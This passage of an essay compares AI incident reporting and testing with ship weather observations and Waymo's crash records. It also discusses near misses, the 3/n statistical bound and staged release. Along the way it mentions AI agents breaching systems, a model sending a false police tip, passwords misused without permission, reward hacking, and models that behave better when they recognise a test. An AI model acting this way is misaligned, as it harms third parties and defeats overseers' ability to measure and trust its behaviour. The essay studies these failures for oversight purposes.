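They would also report certain near misses. Members couldn't avoid reporting an event by saying that the AI system had believed it was in a simulation, since "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". They would have to preserve prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.

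The draft sets several deadlines, some of which come from Cybersecurity Dive:

| Deadline | What a member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on progress with repairs |

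SAFE would look for failures that recur in several organisations and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish reusable tests and detection rules. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, said that near misses would be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

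The weakest part of the draft is its legal protection. Axios found no formal safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields a company from some penalties if it reports. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing threat intelligence. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But the habit may not carry over, because threat intelligence is mostly about attackers, while a SAFE report would often describe a member's own agent attacking someone else.

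Accascina also objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body with no commercial interest in aviation. Accascina accepts that companies should lead the work, but wants public institutions to help define incidents and distribute the lessons. This would be easier to arrange now than after members have settled on their own categories.

The proposal doesn't seem to have got much further. Virtualization Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reported a change of governance in early September, which Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* described as a takeover from Nvidia. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments then, and there has been no clear sign since that it has begun collecting reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance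 when it published the draft, so SAFE would have lacked two of the companies whose models had caused the incidents that prompted it.

SAFE would not record the hospital's wrong dose even if every company took part. Its triggers concern security, and the model that wrote 50 milligrams did not breach any system.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that companies should have to report the most serious events. The dispute is mostly about near misses.

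The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary reporting channels are generally better than mandatory ones. It argues that a broad legal duty would bury important reports under trivial ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum represents companies that such a duty would bind, so it has an interest in opposing one, but its concerns are reasonable.

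The nine industries that Wei and Heim studied, which include nuclear power, aviation, medicine and railways, give voluntary reporting some support. In these industries, reporting severe harm is generally compulsory, while reporting near misses tends to be voluntary. Wei and Heim explain that a system can be designed for learning or for holding companies to account, but rarely does both well, because people who fear a fine are less candid. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes.

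Near misses are also too numerous to ignore. In one hospital study, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. A law that required reports only of major harm would have missed nearly all the incidents that the hospital could have learned from.

But voluntary systems depend on companies wanting to join, as the railways show. Compulsory reporting can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite research that found, on average, 10.1 per cent fewer complaints of identity theft where companies had to report data breaches to a state's attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole. This is some of the best evidence in the dispute because it concerns what happened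 to consumers, not just the number of reports. However, it comes from data theft, which is usually easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot.

GovAI wants compulsory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and a trial of safe harbours. Its main example is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

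*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes an even broader reporting duty. Before releasing a frontier model, a provider would write down its reasons for believing the model safe. Any event that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident, and the provider would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it. This would catch many near misses, but even a single surprising test result might count, so officials could receive a great many reports.

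The US government has so far chosen voluntary reporting for near misses. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, dates the official guidance 16 October 2026. Hoefer says it covers the training and testing of advanced agents and defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed behaviour that compromises an operator's safeguards. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Companies can report control incidents and near misses to the NSA and two other federal agencies. Earlier that month, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

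Both sides concentrate on what a company should do after it discovers a failure, but a company may take a long time to discover one. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would not have shortened the two months before Anthropic detected the tip. It may even discourage companies from looking for failures, since they have no duty to report what they haven't found.

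The ships' scheme suggests a different division between compulsory and voluntary reporting, though this is an inference and no government is known to have tried it. The law could require large providers to check a random sample of tasks every month and report the number of failures, while leaving detailed accounts of near misses to a confidential, voluntary system. Companies would then have to look for failures whether or not they expected to find any. A company could cheat by using a classifier that misses most failures, so the law would also have to require testing the classifiers on a shared set of tasks. Small deployers could be exempt, because a clinic with one chatbot can't afford a team of reviewers.

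### Who could be the port meteorological officer?

Companies would need help running such a scheme from people who, like the port officers who help ships, have no power to fine them. These people would need enough technical knowledge to examine a company's classifier and enough independence for others to believe the results.

An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum or SAFE would have the knowledge and probably the companies' trust. SAFE's proposed tests and detection rules could serve as a reference standard, like the barometer a port officer carries on board to check the ship's own. But a body that depends on its members may hesitate to tell the largest one that its classifier is poor, or at least to disclose this to anyone else.

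Insurers would have good reason to check carefully, because they pay for failures. But they would also base a company's premium on what they found, so the company might be no more candid with them than with a regulator.

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends a central organisation to sort reports of flaws and pass them to everyone affected. This wouldn't be enough, because an organisation that only waits for reports can't tell why a company sends none.

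The best candidate is probably a public body that doesn't regulate AI. In the United States, this could be the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and is one of the three agencies that will receive near-miss reports under the October guidance. But the other two are security agencies, and companies may doubt that a report to NIST will stay there. NASA's system works partly because pilots know that the FAA won't see their names. NIST would need a similar legal barrier and staff who could spend time at companies.

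These staff should visit deployers as well as the big AI laboratories. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the shop or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency. A patient given the wrong dose will likewise tell the hospital or the pharmacist, so an AI port officer would find the evidence there.

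Many people use open-weight models without a provider that an AI office could visit. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent incident reporting on open models and agents, and note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. No office could visit all of those users. The work of port officers suggests a partial solution, since WMO expects them to help any ship whose master asks, whatever its flag. An AI office could offer free recording software and advice to anyone who asked, and concentrate its visits on hospitals, banks and other places where a failure could do the most harm.

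## When is a dedicated test fleet still needed?

Visits to hospitals and banks would improve records of AI systems already in use, but not of systems not yet in use. Weather services once filled gaps in merchant ships' reports by sending out their own ships.

### Weather ships

The head of the French weather service proposed stationary weather ships in 1921 to help shipping and future transatlantic flights. They proved useful in the Second World War, and by 1948 the International Civil Aviation Organization had set up a network of 13. Each ship held a fixed position, reported the surface weather every hour and launched balloons to measure the air above.

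A weather ship reporting hourly would send 8,760 reports a year, about 33 times as many as the average ship in Hong Kong's voluntary fleet sent in 2021. Weather ships also stayed in place during storms, which merchant ships avoid, so researchers valued their wind and wave records.

A ship that stays in one place can provide a standard for checking reports from passing ships. Researchers compared 20 years of data from station Papa, in the north-east Pacific, with reports from nearby merchant ships to look for biases in the merchant ships' readings. The stationary ship's data could also have errors, as the uncorrected winds from *Cumulus* showed.

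All this was expensive. British weather ships spent 27 days at sea and then 15 in port, so keeping one station occupied took more than one and a half ships, each with a crew of 53. By contrast, a merchant ship's report takes an officer a few minutes during a watch.

A dedicated fleet goes where its sponsors need it, which may not be where data are sparsest. The weather ships had sampling gaps partly because they served aviation. In 1952, two Pacific stations moved 20 to 30 miles south to lie under the air routes to Honolulu. The network left most of the southern hemisphere uncovered, and merchant ships' reports are also sparsest there.

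Cheaper automatic buoys began to replace the ships in the 1970s, and the United States retired its last one in 1977. The international agreement ended in 1985. Norway kept one ship, *Polarfront*, on station until 1 January 2010.

One of these withdrawals came too early. The ship at station Romeo, in the Bay of Biscay, was recalled because of budget problems before a buoy was in place. Some people blamed the recall for the poor warning of the Great Storm of 1987, which did extensive damage in southern England and northern France. An AI company that cut back its safety tests because it had plenty of customer data would take a similar risk, unless it first checked that the data covered the same failures.

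### What a clean record proves

The main advantage of routine operation is its volume, and a short calculation shows how much volume matters. Suppose a system has completed n tasks without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

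(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million tasks without a failure.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse, it would have to cover

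3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, the hundred cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months of driving, would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the safety of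 these cars before release.

The 3/n rule holds only if every failure would have been noticed. If a classifier catches only a share s of failures, the bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × s). For example, if a classifier that catches half of all failures finds none in a million tasks, the bound is the same as for 500,000 tasks checked perfectly. Tasks that nobody checks provide no evidence about the failure rate, however many there are.

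### From test cars to taxis

Driverless taxis are the closest real case, because the same technology has run both as a test fleet and as a business. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, almost always with a trained operator ready to take over. It had 11 crashes and no deaths. By the 3/n rule, that was too few miles to rule out a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

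By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the taxis covered about 50 million miles in three months. At that pace, they would drive another 275 million in about 16 months.

This growth has made some earlier forecasts out of date. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average US driver.

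It is tempting to set 271.3 million miles beside RAND's 275 million and call the question nearly settled. But the RAND figure applies only to a record without deaths, and Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant comparison. It publishes rates for more common outcomes, per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
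|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any airbag inflated | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row works out to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. There are also enough records to show where the cars do best. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169.

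An independent study came to a similar overall conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies have had to send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, since 2021. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Their first problem was that the reports included many events that no ordinary driver would mention to the police, such as scraping the underside of the car while turning into a car park. They cut the records down in stages:

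| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records filed, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to police | 159 |
| Waymo crashes only | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver | 64 |

Waymo's 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower (95 per cent range: 60 to 75 per cent).

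Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion. As a check, they looked for signs that the police had become involved, and found them in 68 per cent of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42 per cent of the borderline ones and 16 per cent of the others. This pattern suggests that their judgements were sensible.

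Even 50 million miles was too few to measure the rates of rarer events precisely. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19 per cent above the human one, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62 per cent below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. They had no fatal crashes. At the rate Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers on the same kinds of road, about 1.1 would be expected, and there would be none about one time in three by chance alone.

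According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 25 of Waymo's 89 reportable crashes happened during supervised test driving, but these can't be converted into a rate because Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage. Other companies don't publish even their driverless mileage, so Cruise's 41 reportable crashes without a human driver can't be compared with Waymo's 64.

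A crash rate for supervised cars would also be hard to interpret, because the operator is there to prevent crashes. After an operator takes over, the developer has to work out what the car would have done alone. The same problem arises when a company tests an AI agent with a person approving every action.

### Which human driver?

Much of the argument about driverless taxis is about the human drivers they are compared with. According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, partly to keep their insurance premiums down. Driverless taxi companies, by contrast, report nearly everything.

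Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without this adjustment, its taxis would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than people, instead of 82 per cent.

Geography probably affects the human benchmark more than the correction for unreported crashes does. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS found 1.27, less than a fifth as many. The correction explains only a small part of this gap. The two figures cover different years, but most of the gap probably comes from the choice of streets. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and dense districts tend to have more crashes. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate is well below both benchmarks, but anyone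 who quotes a percentage for San Francisco should say which one it uses.

Another objection is that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for judging whether driverless taxis make today's streets safer, but a poor one for judging whether they drive as well as a careful person. Teoh and colleagues consider both questions legitimate.

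They also found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty when they crashed. Empty cars lower the injury rate without any improvement in driving. This can't explain the whole difference, because airbags also inflated much less often, and that doesn't depend on whether anyone is aboard.

Some critics reject the comparison more broadly. In January, Zipper argued in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) that nobody yet knew. The IIHS study has since weakened that position for crashes in general, though not for deaths. Impact NYC claimed in a report that Waymo's cars had a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls the claim wrong. Professional drivers are a reasonable benchmark for a taxi, but Waymo knows of no public data that give both their mileage and their crashes across a wide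 range of outcomes. Waymo's whole record also includes only about three serious crashes, so one or two more would change its rate a great deal.

The same argument will probably come up about AI systems in other work. If a hospital compares a model's dosing errors with doctors' earlier ones, it will need to know how many of the doctors' errors went unrecorded.

The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Their method will become impractical because someone has to read every crash description and the number of crashes keeps growing. Waymo supports better reporting, but Axios reports that legislation in Congress has stalled.

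### Failures too serious to wait for

Driverless taxis show how much a commercial fleet can reveal, but someone first had to decide they were safe enough to carry passengers. For some AI failures, such as helping a terrorist make a weapon, waiting for the first case in ordinary use would be unacceptable.

A test can create on purpose a situation that seldom arises by itself. The failure rate is the product of two numbers:

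failure rate = how often the situation arises × how often the system then fails

Suppose that in one of every 100,000 tasks, an AI agent comes across a password it has no permission to use, and that it uses the password in 1% of those cases. It would then misuse a password once in ten million tasks. A company that relied on ordinary use would have to check 30 million tasks and find no misuse to show that the rate was no higher than that. A tester who planted such a password in each of 1,000 tasks would expect about ten misuses.

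Customers' logs can show how often agents find stray passwords in real work, which the test can't. Multiplying the two results gives a rate that neither gives alone. Using the test and the logs together in this way is an inference from the arithmetic, and it works only if the planted passwords are like the ones agents really find.

Waymo has tested its driving system on a similar principle. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its system into the simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

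These results are useful, but Waymo was testing its own system on crashes that humans had caused. We can learn little from such a test about mistakes that people seldom make. In 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, then dragged the victim along. A developer with only old crash files might not have thought to test for that.

Road tests can do harm, as when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. AI testing carries a similar risk, since some security tests in 2026 reached real systems outside the test.

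### New models, repeated conditions and full records

A new model has no record of use when its developer decides whether to release it, so tests are the only direct evidence. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. A service that handles a million tasks a day completes 3,000 in less than five minutes, though someone still has to check them.

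This suggests releasing a model in stages, and Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for cars for a similar reason. A provider could start with a few thousand customers, check a random sample of their tasks, and expand only if the failure rate stayed low. The provider would still have to test the model before release, because even the first customers could be harmed.

The predecessor's record helps somewhat but can mislead. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since dividing them would leave too few for each. If it had used ten releases for equal distances, each would have had only 27 million miles. A record of no deaths over that distance could not rule out a death rate ten times the human one. Waymo therefore approves new software by testing it against set criteria before each release, rather than by using its road record. It uses the road data afterwards to check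 whether that process worked.

Tests also let developers repeat the same conditions. Suppose an old model and a new one each write the same 1,000 test letters. The old model gets 30 doses wrong and the new one 20, and both make errors in 15 of the same letters. The new model has fixed 15 errors and introduced 5. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 per cent of the time. If each model had written a different set of 1,000 letters, the same totals would be much weaker evidence of improvement, because equally accurate models would produce a gap at least that large about 15 per cent of the time.

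Dedicated testing is still needed for conditions that rarely come up in ordinary use. Waymo's data cover 271.3 million miles but contain almost no evidence about driving in snow, because none of the cities included gets much of it. A model that has written a million discharge letters in English may have written very few in Somali. A hospital that plans to use it for Somali speakers should test it on Somali letters first.

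Finally, testers can keep complete records. They know the right dose because they wrote the doctor's notes, and no patient's privacy is at stake. Records of ordinary use are much less complete. Companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read, and had blacked out some entirely. AI customers with zero-retention agreements leave no record.

### When the model recognises the test

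Unlike a car's brakes, which work the same way whether or not they are being tested, AI models increasingly recognise tests, and a model that does so may behave better than it would in deployment.

The effect on a test could be large. Suppose a model fails 1 per cent of the time when it takes a task for real work and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the measured failure rate will be

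0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

which is a tenth of the rate in ordinary use. Clean results become less informative too. In 10,000 clean tests, only the 1,000 that the model took for real work say anything about how it behaves there, so the upper bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. Testers seldom know the exact share, because a model's written reasoning may not reveal what it has recognised. The tests it fails to recognise may also be unusually simple ones.

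This example assumes the worst. A model can recognise a test and still behave as usual, so a high recognition rate is a reason to doubt the results, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci are similarly careful. They warn that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another, where the tools, incentives or monitoring differ, but they don't conclude that deployed models are inherently deceptive.

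Tests can also miss failures for reasons unrelated to recognition. A test that lasts one message can't detect two problems that Kasneci and Kasneci describe: conversations that gradually become dangerous even though each message looks harmless, and agents that store a false statement in memory and later treat it as fact.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. OpenAI did this, but its forecast for calculator hacking was still far too low.

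A company could check its tests against routine data. It could use the same classifier to measure dosing errors, false claims of finished work and misuse of passwords, both in its tests and in a random sample of ordinary tasks. If the tests predicted dosing errors well but found far too few misused passwords, the company would know to distrust its test results on passwords. Researchers at sea used weather ships to check merchant ships, but AI companies may have to do the reverse and check dedicated tests against ordinary use, at least for failures common enough to appear in both.

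This check is weakest for catastrophic behaviour, where it matters most, because nobody can compare test results with the rate in ordinary use if the behaviour has never happened there. A company can see whether its tests predicted milder behaviour of the same kind, such as small breaches of permission, but that evidence is indirect because a model might behave differently when the stakes are higher.

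### Dividing the work

The table applies these arguments to different kinds of AI failure. The assignments are inferences, and a failure may belong in more than one row.

| Type of failure | What can measure it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Common errors, such as wrong doses in letters | Routine data | Ordinary use supplies enough cases and the real mix of tasks |
| Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot | Routine data, with follow-up of users | They develop over months, and most tests are short |
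| Errors of a model not yet released | Dedicated tests | The model has no record of use |
| Errors in conditions that customers seldom meet | Dedicated tests | Ordinary use supplies too few cases |
| Catastrophic failures, such as help with a weapon | Dedicated tests, with near misses from routine data | Nobody should wait for the first case, but near misses can show what the tests left out |
| Rare misuse of access, such as using a stray password | Both | Tests measure how often the agent fails when tempted, and logs show how often the temptation arises |
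| Changes between model versions | Both | Tests give both versions the same tasks, and routine data show whether customers see the difference |
| Misbehaviour that a model avoids when it recognises a test | Both | A gap between the two rates may be the only sign of it |
| Kinds of failure that nobody has thought of | Mainly user reports and routine data, followed by tests | Testers can look only for what they have imagined, but can reproduce a failure once someone reports it |
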